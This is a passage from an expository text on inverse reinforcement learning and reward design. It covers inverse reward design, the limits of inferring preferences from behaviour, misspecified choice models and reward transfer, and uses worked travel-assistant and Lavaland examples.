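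The choice model made little difference to accuracy. Barnes and colleagues devised a method that considers all routes for the next few turns and only the best route after that. It is the same as the Bayesian model if this horizon is one turn, and the same as the maximum-entropy model if it is unlimited. A horizon of ten turns worked best, perhaps because drivers also plan in detail only for the near future. But the best versions of all three methods predicted between 49.9% and 50.3% of car trips exactly in the nine urban areas. These differences are too small for predictive accuracy to show which account of people's choices is right.

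The model pools data from all drivers in a region, so it captures nothing specific to any one driver. It does capture local habits, since accuracy dropped when Barnes and colleagues applied one region's model to another. They suggest personalising it with a hierarchical model, a form of partial pooling. One person's trips could provide enough data to adjust a few general weights, such as the penalty for a left turn, but not the separate weights of millions of roads.

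### Treating a stated goal as evidence

People also state their goals, as when an engineer writes a reward function for a robot or a traveller tells her assistant to keep costs down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine should treat such a statement as evidence about the goal, not as its definition. Inverse reward design (IRD) infers the intended reward function from the proxy reward, the one the designer wrote down.

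In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises grass. The robot later encounters lava. Alice's reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight into the lava.

The central assumption of IRD is that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the environments they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these the training environments. In symbols,

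P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces there])

This is the softmax rule again, with proxies as the options. The parameter β now measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions.

Suppose the training map offers two ways to the target, a short cut over two squares of grass or a path of four squares of dirt. Each dirt square costs 1. If a grass square really costs 3, the short cut costs 6 and the path costs 4. If a grass square costs only 1, the short cut costs 2 and the path still costs 4. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. For simplicity, assume that half of the proxies she could have written would do this and half would send the robot over the grass. With β = 1, the probability that she writes a proxy leading to the dirt is

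- e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 if a grass square costs 3;
- e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.12 if it costs 1.

The odds are therefore 7.4 to 1 that grass is expensive, the same as the odds from the traveller's four nights.

Neither route crosses lava, so changing the true value of lava doesn't change either probability. Alice's proxy therefore contains no information about lava, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay at the prior, as long as the prior doesn't tie the value of lava to that of grass or dirt. This is true even if her proxy includes a number for lava, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour on her map.

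### The normalising constant

The denominators above have only two terms. In general, the denominator is a sum over every proxy the designer could have written:

Z(w) = Σ exp(β × true reward, under w, of the behaviour each proxy produces)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward function. To compute Z(w), the robot must solve a planning problem for every possible proxy and score each resulting behaviour under every candidate. Z(w) is needed because without it, a candidate that gave a high reward to every route would look likely whatever Alice wrote.

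Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The second turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. The robot computes how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward function from those demonstrations. A larger β represents more confidence in Alice's skill as a designer.

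### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot can reach the target over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or by a detour over six squares of dirt. Its prior gives equal probability to three values of lava:

| True value of a lava square | Straight across | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | −12 | −6 |
| −1 | −4 | −6 |
| +7 | +4 | −6 |
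| Average | −4 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward function drives into the lava. Acting on that average was the best policy in Ramachandran and Amir's setting, but the average discards all information about risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the route whose worst result in the sample is best. The worst result is −12 for the route through the lava and −6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

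Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because only differences in reward matter and so the zero is arbitrary. If an analyst sets the zero so that one option scores 0 under every candidate reward function, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. One solution is to assign zero to the robot's starting position, so that it stays put when the reward is very uncertain. A travel assistant designed this way would book nothing when very uncertain about the traveller's preferences.

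Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

- **Lava has its own label.** The proxy gives lava a weight, but the training maps contain none.
- **Two sensors disagree.** Both sensors identify the terrain correctly in training. At test time, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
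- **The robot sees only raw measurements.** Each square produces 50 numbers, and the designer fits a reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target.
- **A classifier comes first.** It labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer attaches rewards to the labels.

The robots that used IRD reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions, while robots that took the proxy literally often entered it. When the sensors disagreed, the cautious robot headed for a target that both recognised. The results with raw measurements were similar. All methods did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

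These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The environments were small and built to illustrate the problem, and no human designer took part.

### Reading an instruction in context

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD with how people interpret what others say. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Listeners consider what else the speaker could have said, much as the denominator in IRD covers the other proxies Alice could have written.

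An instruction to a travel assistant can be read in the same way. For example, a traveller might write "take the cheapest flight" while looking at a list of direct daytime flights. An assistant that took this literally would later book her a cheaper flight with two changes and a night in an airport. Under IRD, the instruction is good evidence about how she ranks direct daytime flights by price, but not about how much she would pay to avoid a night in an airport, since no flight on her list involved one.

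### Asking the designer to compare

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) also uses an example about booking flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best flight for her on the training list is a direct one for $7. She first tells her assistant to minimise price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later books one.

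The training list included overnight flights, but Alice's final reward function only shows which flight she considers best. To learn more, the assistant has to ask her about options that aren't the best. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so avoiding an overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

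Like CAPE, the program picks the question that should be most informative. It discounts questions that Alice would answer almost at random, because those answers would be unpredictable but uninformative. Alice can either choose from a short list of reward functions or set the weights of one or a few features while the rest stay fixed.

Mindermann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary IRD in simulations with 100 flights and 20 features, and in a navigation task. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen short questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary IRD, and well-chosen questions reduced it further. A simulated designer that followed the assumed choice model gave all the answers, so real people would probably give less useful ones.

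These questions can't solve the lava problem, because choices between behaviours in the training environment can't reveal the value of a feature that is missing from it. Mindermann and colleagues propose designing new training environments that include the missing feature.

### One reward function for each situation

Designers often find that a reward function works in one environment and fails in the next, and that fixing the second breaks the first. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each environment. Their program treats each one as evidence about a single true reward function and multiplies the probabilities:

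P(true | proxies) ∝ P(true) × Π P(proxyᵢ | true, environmentᵢ)

Two online experiments compared designing a separate reward function for each environment with writing one for all environments. Thirty participants used sliders to set rewards for a grid world, and sixty did so for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Each participant tried both approaches. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

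Part of this gain could have come from treating the proxies as evidence, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single reward functions. This reduced regret in the grid world, but separate design was still better.

Writing separate reward functions had a smaller advantage across a wider range of problems, taking 25.7% less time and producing 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, writing separate functions was no easier than writing one, and with only two features both tasks were easy.

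Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path and asked for a reward function that would produce it, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. The study therefore shows that people can translate a known goal into numbers more easily one situation at a time. A traveller could similarly give her assistant one set of instructions for business trips and another for holidays. But the method assumes that both sets come from a single reward function, which would be wrong if the business instructions reflect what her employer wants.

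### Objections to inverse reward design

Worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the person would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava. In the table above, the robot loses 10 points by taking the detour if lava is worth +7. A travel assistant that worked this way would never book a hotel with a feature the traveller hadn't mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. This seems right for an assistant, because a question takes little time and IRD helps the assistant choose which one to ask. If the assistant's beliefs about a feature are still at the prior, the traveller's instructions contained nothing about that feature, and the assistant should ask before booking.

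The method can also fail because the true reward function isn't among the candidates. If the robot in Lavaland described terrain by its colour values and considered only weighted sums of them, probably none of its candidates would rank dirt, grass and lava correctly. Mindermann and colleagues found that such failures can be hard to notice, because the program can become very confident and still perform badly in new environments. This happened when the true reward depended on combinations of features but the program considered only simple sums. Adding the combinations to the candidates fixed the problem, even though the questions to the designer still used simple sums. But someone has to suspect that simple sums are too limited before they would add the combinations.

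IRD also assumes that the designer's reward function works well in training, apart from random errors. A low β allows for more of these errors, but not for systematic ones. If Alice always exaggerates the importance of speed, each further reward function she writes will make the robot more confident in the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest modelling such biases and studying how real people design rewards. It is encouraging that Ratner and colleagues' participants wrote useful reward functions, but they could see the right behaviour while writing them.

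Finally, the robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the traveller set up her assistant for business trips with the instruction "book the cheapest hotel". If the assistant knows about her employer's price limit, it can infer that only one hotel on each list was allowed. Any instruction would have led to the same booking, so the assistant can't learn from this one how she weighs price against quiet. If it doesn't know about the limit, it will conclude by the same calculation that she cares about price above all.

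## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning can return a reward function that fits a person's behaviour perfectly but is wrong, even when the model of how they make choices is right. When that model is also unknown, as it usually is with real people, the same behaviour is consistent with any set of preferences.

### What stays open when the choice model is known

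Suppose a traveller takes a quiet hotel over a noisy one on 80% of nights. Under the softmax rule, her choices reveal only that

β × (u(quiet) − u(noisy)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The gap in utility could be 0.139 with β = 10, which would mean she has a mild preference and follows it carefully, or 13.9 with β = 0.1, which would mean she has a strong preference and follows it carelessly.

This ambiguity of scale is harmless for most of what an assistant does, because all the combinations predict the same choices, rank the hotels in the same order and imply the same trade-offs. If a quiet room adds 1.4 to a hotel's score and each extra euro subtracts 0.07, quiet is worth 20 euros to her, because β multiplies both numbers and cancels out when one is divided by the other. Scale matters when the assistant compares people. If her husband picks central hotels just as reliably as she picks quiet ones, the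 assistant can't tell from their separate bookings whose preference is stronger, so those bookings don't determine which hotel the couple should share.

Behaviour also doesn't show whether someone is choosing for a reward now or one later. In the earlier example of the free night, the chain's total of 6.7 came from a room worth 4 tonight plus a free night worth 3 next month, discounted by 0.9. The rival's total was 5. If the chain's room were worth 6.7 to her and the free night nothing, the totals would be the same, and with β = 1 she would still book the chain with probability 85%. So we can't tell from her bookings alone whether she wants the free night or loves the chain's rooms.

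In general, we can pick any number Φ(s) for each state s and define a new reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In the example, Φ is 3 when she holds a free night and 0 otherwise. Booking the chain tonight gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and everything she could do with the free night in hand loses 3. Using it falls from 3 to 0 and staying at home falls from 0 to −3, so next month's choice doesn't change either. Over a whole sequence of actions the additions and subtractions cancel, apart from the Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

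Researchers call this change potential shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under softmax choice with a fixed β, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping or by how they divide an action's expected reward among its possible outcomes.

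Choice probabilities don't contain enough information to determine a person's rewards. If a person faces ten situations with three options in each, the probabilities provide 20 independent numbers, but the reward function has 30. Economists fill the gap by fixing one reward per situation in advance, but Rawat and Rust warn that if those fixed values are wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

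Shaping is harmless as long as the consequences of each action and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under these conditions, all the reward functions that fit give the same difference in value between any two policies. An assistant could correctly advise the traveller that the chain is better by 1.7 without knowing why. But if the chain abolishes the free night, the first reward function gives her a 27% chance of booking the chain, while the second still gives 85%.

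In the extreme case, the reward function only restates the behaviour. If we set each reward to the logarithm of the choice probability, the chain gets −0.17, the rival gets −1.87, and the future has no value. These rewards fit the behaviour exactly, and the same method works for any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person is pursuing anything.

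### A chess player who keeps losing

Suppose a man plays at his chess club every week and nearly always loses. Tonight he leaves his queen where his opponent can take it. Most onlookers would say that he wants to win and isn't very good. Other explanations fit his moves equally well:

| Choice model | Reward function | Why he left the queen there |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the best move but sees only two moves ahead | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | He wanted to win and missed the threat |
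| Rational: makes the most rewarding move | 1 for the move he makes in each position, 0 for any other | He wanted to make exactly this move |
| Anti-rational: makes the least rewarding move | −1 for the move he makes in each position, 0 for any other | He wanted to make any move but this one |
| Habit: makes these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wanted nothing |

"He is rational and wants to lose" wouldn't quite fit, because a skilled player who wanted to lose would do it faster. The mismatch disappears if we assume instead that he is rewarded for the particular move he makes in each position. All four rows then predict the same moves, so watching more games can't distinguish between them.

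Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a formal argument with three premises:

1. The observer has only behaviour to go on, although in unlimited quantity. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
2. Any choice model is allowed, however strange.
3. Many pairs of a choice model and a reward function fit the behaviour, and a preference for simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair.

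They conclude that nobody can work out what a person wants from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone.

The first two premises imply that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a choice model p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the p that returns π for every reward function.

Someone who relies on behaviour alone to judge what a person wants can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant must book one of two hotels, each worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

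### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the choice model and the reward function.

Take the simplest pair that fits the chess player. Applying its choice model to its reward function produces his policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the last three rows of the table. If c is the length of those extra lines, it follows that:

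- each of those three pairs is at most c longer than the simplest pair that fits;
- if (p, R) fits, then (−p, −R) fits too and differs in length by at most c, where −p is the choice model that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative.

The second result means that the explanation "he wants to win and plays imperfectly" is about as simple as "he wants to lose and imperfectly pursues the opposite of what he wants".

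Armstrong and Mindermann prove these two results, but only conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They have good reason to, since a true account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price the person would pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. But the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair were as simple as any other, its reversed version would be about equally simple.

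One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but the inventor would have to know the true pair already. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the choice model and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one that uses habit in half of all positions and a reward for his own moves in the other half.

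A more promising idea is to look inside the program. The shortest program that reproduces the man's moves might score positions by how close they are to a win and search two moves ahead. We could call those scores his reward function, but we could also treat the entire program as the "habit" in the table and set his reward to zero. A preference for simplicity may find the right program without showing which part of it represents what he wants.

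Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has an excellent hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell which is true from her reasoning, because one calculation uses the cards and the other uses Bob's confidence. But the observer would first have to know what each part of the calculation represents, which is not labelled in her brain.

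### Modelling people's biases, or learning them

The second premise is easy to dispute, because nobody seriously believes that people are anti-rational. If we allow only choice models with familiar human biases, we can infer much more about what someone wants from their behaviour.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a walker who gives in to temptation. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Her walk wasn't the best way to get either meal. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, another branch of the shop would have suited her better.

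Her route makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically, meaning that rewards lose value steeply over the first few minutes of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose a reward t minutes away counts for its full value divided by 1 + t. The doughnut is worth 6, the café meal 10, and the café is three minutes beyond the shop. Five minutes before the shop, the doughnut counts for 6/6 = 1 and the meal for 10/9, or about 1.1, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Another walker, Beth, foresees that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

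An observer who assumed the softmax rule would at first treat Alice's stop as a random error, but after enough such walks would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues instead infer her bias and preferences together, so they can conclude that she prefers the café and is easily tempted.

Under strong enough assumptions, the data can reveal the size of a bias. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) considers people who apply one extra discount to everything after the present and know they do. It proves that their choices determine this extra discount exactly. Earlier work by Abbring and colleagues had only narrowed it to a set of possible values.

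But we can't justify the assumptions from behaviour alone. Alice's walk also fits someone who wants to go to the café when she is far away, wants a doughnut when she reaches the shop door, and makes no mistake at either point. If we call her stop at the shop a lapse, we are deciding which of these wants counts.

The alternative is to learn the choice model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their program starts from a noisily rational choice model with many adjustable parameters and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this a promising first attempt and point out that it assumes both that the true choice model is close to noisy rationality and that the program can learn from some examples in which the rewards are known. According to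 Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties.

In the chess case, a researcher could pay the man to win some games, learn what kinds of error he makes, and look for the same errors in games where his aims are unknown. This would work only if the money made him want to win and he kept making the same kinds of error afterwards.

### Asking the person

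The chess player may tell us he wants to win, groan when he loses and pay for lessons. These are useful evidence, but the theorem covers them too, because they are all behaviour and could all be part of a habit. To treat his words as evidence of what he wants, we have to assume that people mostly know what they want and mostly say so.

People do not always have fixed preferences that they can report accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions changed what people reported about their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. People also fail to notice some of their own biases, and they form some preferences only when asked. Facebook users' scrolling favoured one group's posts, while their survey answers favoured neither group. More scrolling data or more surveys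 of the same kind could not have settled which to believe.

Yet people constantly work out what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem also applies to human observers, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They use the term "normative assumptions" for these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

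People don't completely agree on how to explain behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. But shared assumptions can still be good, and a machine could use them without contradicting the theorem. An assistant could learn from how people talk about each other that a man who pays for chess lessons probably wants to win. It would then depend on those people's ideas of what counts as a mistake, so it might misjudge an unusual person.

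The plausible explanations are also more of a danger in practice than the absurd ones, because an assistant is unlikely to conclude that a traveller is anti-rational. If she always books at the last minute, she may be disorganised and grateful for a reminder, or she may enjoy being spontaneous and find reminders annoying. More late bookings won't show which is true, and different people would guess differently.

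### A limit on how badly people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice to infer what a person wants. One candidate assumption is a limit on how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set such a limit, ε, for each person they observe and keep every reward function under which that person's behaviour falls short by at most ε.

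Suppose the traveller takes a quiet hotel on 80% of nights and a central one on the rest. Let g, between −1 and 1, be how much more the quiet hotel is worth to her. If g is positive, she loses g on the one night in five she takes the central hotel, an average of 0.2g per night. If g is negative, she loses |g| on the four nights in five she takes the quiet one, an average of 0.8|g|. If her average loss is at most ε = 0.1, g must lie between −0.125 and 0.5.

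The limit rules out a strong preference for central hotels that she keeps choosing against. It also rules out a very strong preference for quiet, because someone who cared that much wouldn't book the central hotel so often. It doesn't rule out g = 0, because a person who is indifferent can't choose badly. Kim and colleagues need further conditions to remove such empty reward functions. If ε is 0.8, the bookings don't rule out any preference.

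When Kim and colleagues observe several people, they keep only the reward functions that satisfy everyone's limit. They prove that in some specially constructed cases this brings them as close as they like to the right answer, while methods based on the softmax rule or on rankings keep a constant error. This approach assumes that the people all share the same true reward function, so it suits a common task, such as operating a robot, better than personal taste. Someone also has to choose ε, which is a normative assumption because ε can't be determined from behaviour alone.

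### How far a slightly wrong choice model misleads

Every practical choice model is at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0.5 their rankings are largely unrelated.

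By this measure, a wrong value of β does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward. That result assumes the observer knows the person's policy exactly. With only four nights of data, a wrong β still makes an assistant too confident or too cautious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rescaling causes a loss when the system then makes its own choices with the assumed amount of randomness. The loss grows with the square of the mismatch, and more demonstrations don't remove it. An assistant that always picks the best hotel avoids this loss.

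A more serious error is to treat β as constant when it varies. Suppose the traveller chooses between quiet and noisy hotels in the morning, when she is alert and β is 2, and decides about breakfast in the evening, when she is tired and β is 0.5. Quiet is worth 1 to her and breakfast 2. She chooses quiet 88% of the time and breakfast 73% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that quiet is worth 2 and breakfast 1, reversing her actual preferences.

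*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem in language models trained on people's judgements of the models' answers. Earlier methods used one value of β for all judgements or adjusted it to the difficulty of the task. The new method also varies β with the answers a person is comparing, to reduce the effect of cognitive biases.

Errors in the discount factor can be much worse than errors in β. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can reach 0.5 or more. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

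Shaping is the reason. Suppose the traveller's discount factor is 0.89 and the assistant assumes 0.90. The chain with the free night is worth 4 + 0.89 × 3 = 6.67 to her, against 5 for the rival. Two of the reward functions that fit her behaviour under the assistant's assumption are:

| Chain's room tonight | Free night next month | Total at 0.90 | Total at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.97 | 3 | 6.67 | 6.64 |
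| −176.03 | 203 | 6.67 | 4.64 |

Shaping the first reward function with Φ = −200 gives the second. At her real discount factor, the second ranks the chain below the rival, so an assistant that used it would recommend the wrong hotel.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. If the traveller picks the quiet hotel on 50.1% of nights, she prefers it, but an assistant that records 49.9% will infer the opposite. This error can be serious even though she seems almost indifferent, because she may be choosing carelessly between hotels that matter a lot to her, and her behaviour doesn't show how strong her preferences are. Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function's large numbers can come mostly from shaping, which has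 no effect on behaviour.

These are worst-case results. An assistant that expected a free night to be worth about as much as any other night would never choose the reward function with 203 in it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single counterexample is enough to fail their test, and that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some failures. But the restricted set would have to include the true reward function, and choosing the restriction again requires an assumption about what people want.

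*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a milder conclusion from a stronger assumption. If the person's behaviour is exactly right for some reward function close to the true one, then an assistant that uses the inferred rewards loses only about as much as the person does, apart from sampling error. So the practical risk depends on the kind of error. Slight confusion about a goal does limited damage to the inference, but a wrong assumption about which options the person had can be catastrophic, as Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020. The assistant that inferred a love of low prices from forty hotel bookings made that kind of mistake.

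### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Some departures from perfect rationality make wants easier to infer. Suppose a perfectly consistent traveller has three hotels to choose from and takes the quiet one every night. We can't tell from her choices how she ranks the other two. If she instead takes the three hotels on 80%, 15% and 5% of nights, we can use the softmax rule to infer the whole ranking and to calculate that the gap between the second and third is ln 3, or about 1.1, in units of 1/β. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the simplest environments, perfectly optimal behaviour doesn't determine how a person ranks all policies, whereas softmax behaviour does.

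Systematic biases can also help an observer infer what someone wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person near a hole, with two goals in different directions, one worth 4 and the other worth 1. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever goal is better, so an observer learns nothing about the goals from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the better goal, so the observer can tell which one it is.

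However, the observer has to know about the optimism. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, incorrect models of the decision-maker led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Suppose an optimistic traveller books a thirty-minute connection to reach Lisbon in time for dinner. An observer who knows that she underestimates delays can infer that the dinner matters to her. An observer who assumes that she judges the risk correctly may conclude that she doesn't much mind missing a flight.

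## Whether what was learned carries over to new situations

Transfer is how well a model fitted in one context works in another. An assistant depends on it constantly, because a traveller seldom faces exactly the same choice twice. How hard it is depends on what has changed:

- She may face a new question of a known kind, such as another list of hotels for another business trip.
- She may need help in a new domain, as when an assistant that has seen only her hotel bookings has to choose a restaurant.
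- Her circumstances may change, so that the same action leads to a different result. A hotel chain might abolish its free nights, for example.

### When the bus route changes

Suppose a man can commute by train, which takes 30 minutes door to door, or by bus, which takes 40. Each minute of travel lowers his utility by 0.1. The bus follows a river and stops outside his house, while the station is a walk away. He takes the bus on 80% of days. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the bus's utility to him must be about 1.4 higher than the train's. The extra ten minutes lower it by 1, so something else about the bus must add about 2.4. It could be the view of the river or the stop outside his house, and his choices fit both explanations equally well.

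The bus company then moves the route to the motorway. The bus now takes 30 minutes and still stops outside his house, but the view is gone.

| Basis of the prediction | Takes the bus before | Takes the bus after |
|---|---|---|
| He likes the view | 80% | 50% |
| He dislikes the walk | 80% | 92% |
| Copy of his past behaviour | 80% | 80% |

The model that copies the man's past behaviour is wrong whichever explanation is true, by up to 30 percentage points. The correct reward function predicts correctly because it separates what he wants from what the old bus route happened to provide, but the incorrect one is off by 42 points. Inferring a reward function therefore helps with transfer only if the inference is accurate enough.

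Transport planners had the same problem around 1970. Their standard models forecast travel between two zones from the zones' sizes and the travel time. McFadden writes in Access Magazine that it was very hard to get a relevant answer from these models about rerouting a bus line. His own model used details of individual trips, such as the distance to the bus stop and the waiting time. Its forecast for the BART rail system was almost exactly right, and a table in the same article shows that its other forecasts were only a few percentage points off. It predicted that 14.9% of commuters would take the bus and 55.8% would drive alone, and the actual figures were 12.2% and 59.9%.

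### Observing someone in more than one environment

The simplest way to find out why the man takes the bus is to keep watching after the route changes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) works out how much an observer can learn this way. In the paper's set-up, a person performs a series of tasks, each with its own known reward, such as for parking a car. The person also has a private reward, such as for courtesy to other drivers, which is the same in every task but cannot be learned from any single one.

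If the observer can choose the tasks, a binary search finds the private reward quickly. Suppose a quiet room is worth somewhere between 0 and 128 euros to a traveller. Her assistant offers a noisy room that is 64 euros cheaper. If she still takes the quiet one, it must be worth at least 64 euros to her, so the next discount is 96. Seven choices narrow the value to within one euro. In general, the number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the error the observer will accept.

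This result assumes that the person always makes the best choice. If a traveller picked the worse room, the search would move into the wrong half of the range and never return to the correct half.

An assistant usually can't choose which tasks its user faces, so Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order. The assistant acts for the person, and whenever the result falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. Their method keeps a region of reward functions that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre. After each mistake, it removes the part of the region that the demonstration rules out. If the reward function has d features, the assistant makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes in total.

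The assistant can meet this guarantee without ever learning what the person wants. If forty business trips are all alike, one correction is enough to get the rest right, but the assistant may still choose badly for the first family holiday. The guarantee limits only the number of mistakes, so a ruined holiday counts the same as a slightly noisy room. It also requires the assistant to know everything about each task except the private reward, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that didn't know about an employer's price limit.

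When people follow the softmax rule, observing them in two environments can be enough to determine their reward function up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures how much the environments differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines or planes to spaces with more dimensions. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. The larger the second angle, the better the inferred reward transfers to a new environment.

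The size of the difference between two explanations' predictions affects how many bookings are needed to tell them apart. If the hotel chain abolishes the free night, the traveller will book the chain 27% of the time if she was booking for the free night, and 85% of the time if she loves the rooms. About four more bookings would typically be enough to favour the true explanation by 20 to 1. If the chain instead gives the free night to nine guests in ten, the predictions are 81% and 85%, and reaching the same odds would take nearly 600 bookings.

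An observer who can choose between environments should therefore pick the most informative ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward function. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the observer knows β and how each environment works. After the first phase, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

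An environment outside the available set can add a second loss that more demonstrations don't reduce. This loss comes from parts of the reward function that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the old ones, such as the value of lava for Alice's robot.

The paper tests this on simulated decision-makers in small random environments. The table gives the largest loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, in hundredths of a unit of reward. The ten training environments either all differed from one another to a similar degree or differed unevenly:

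| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
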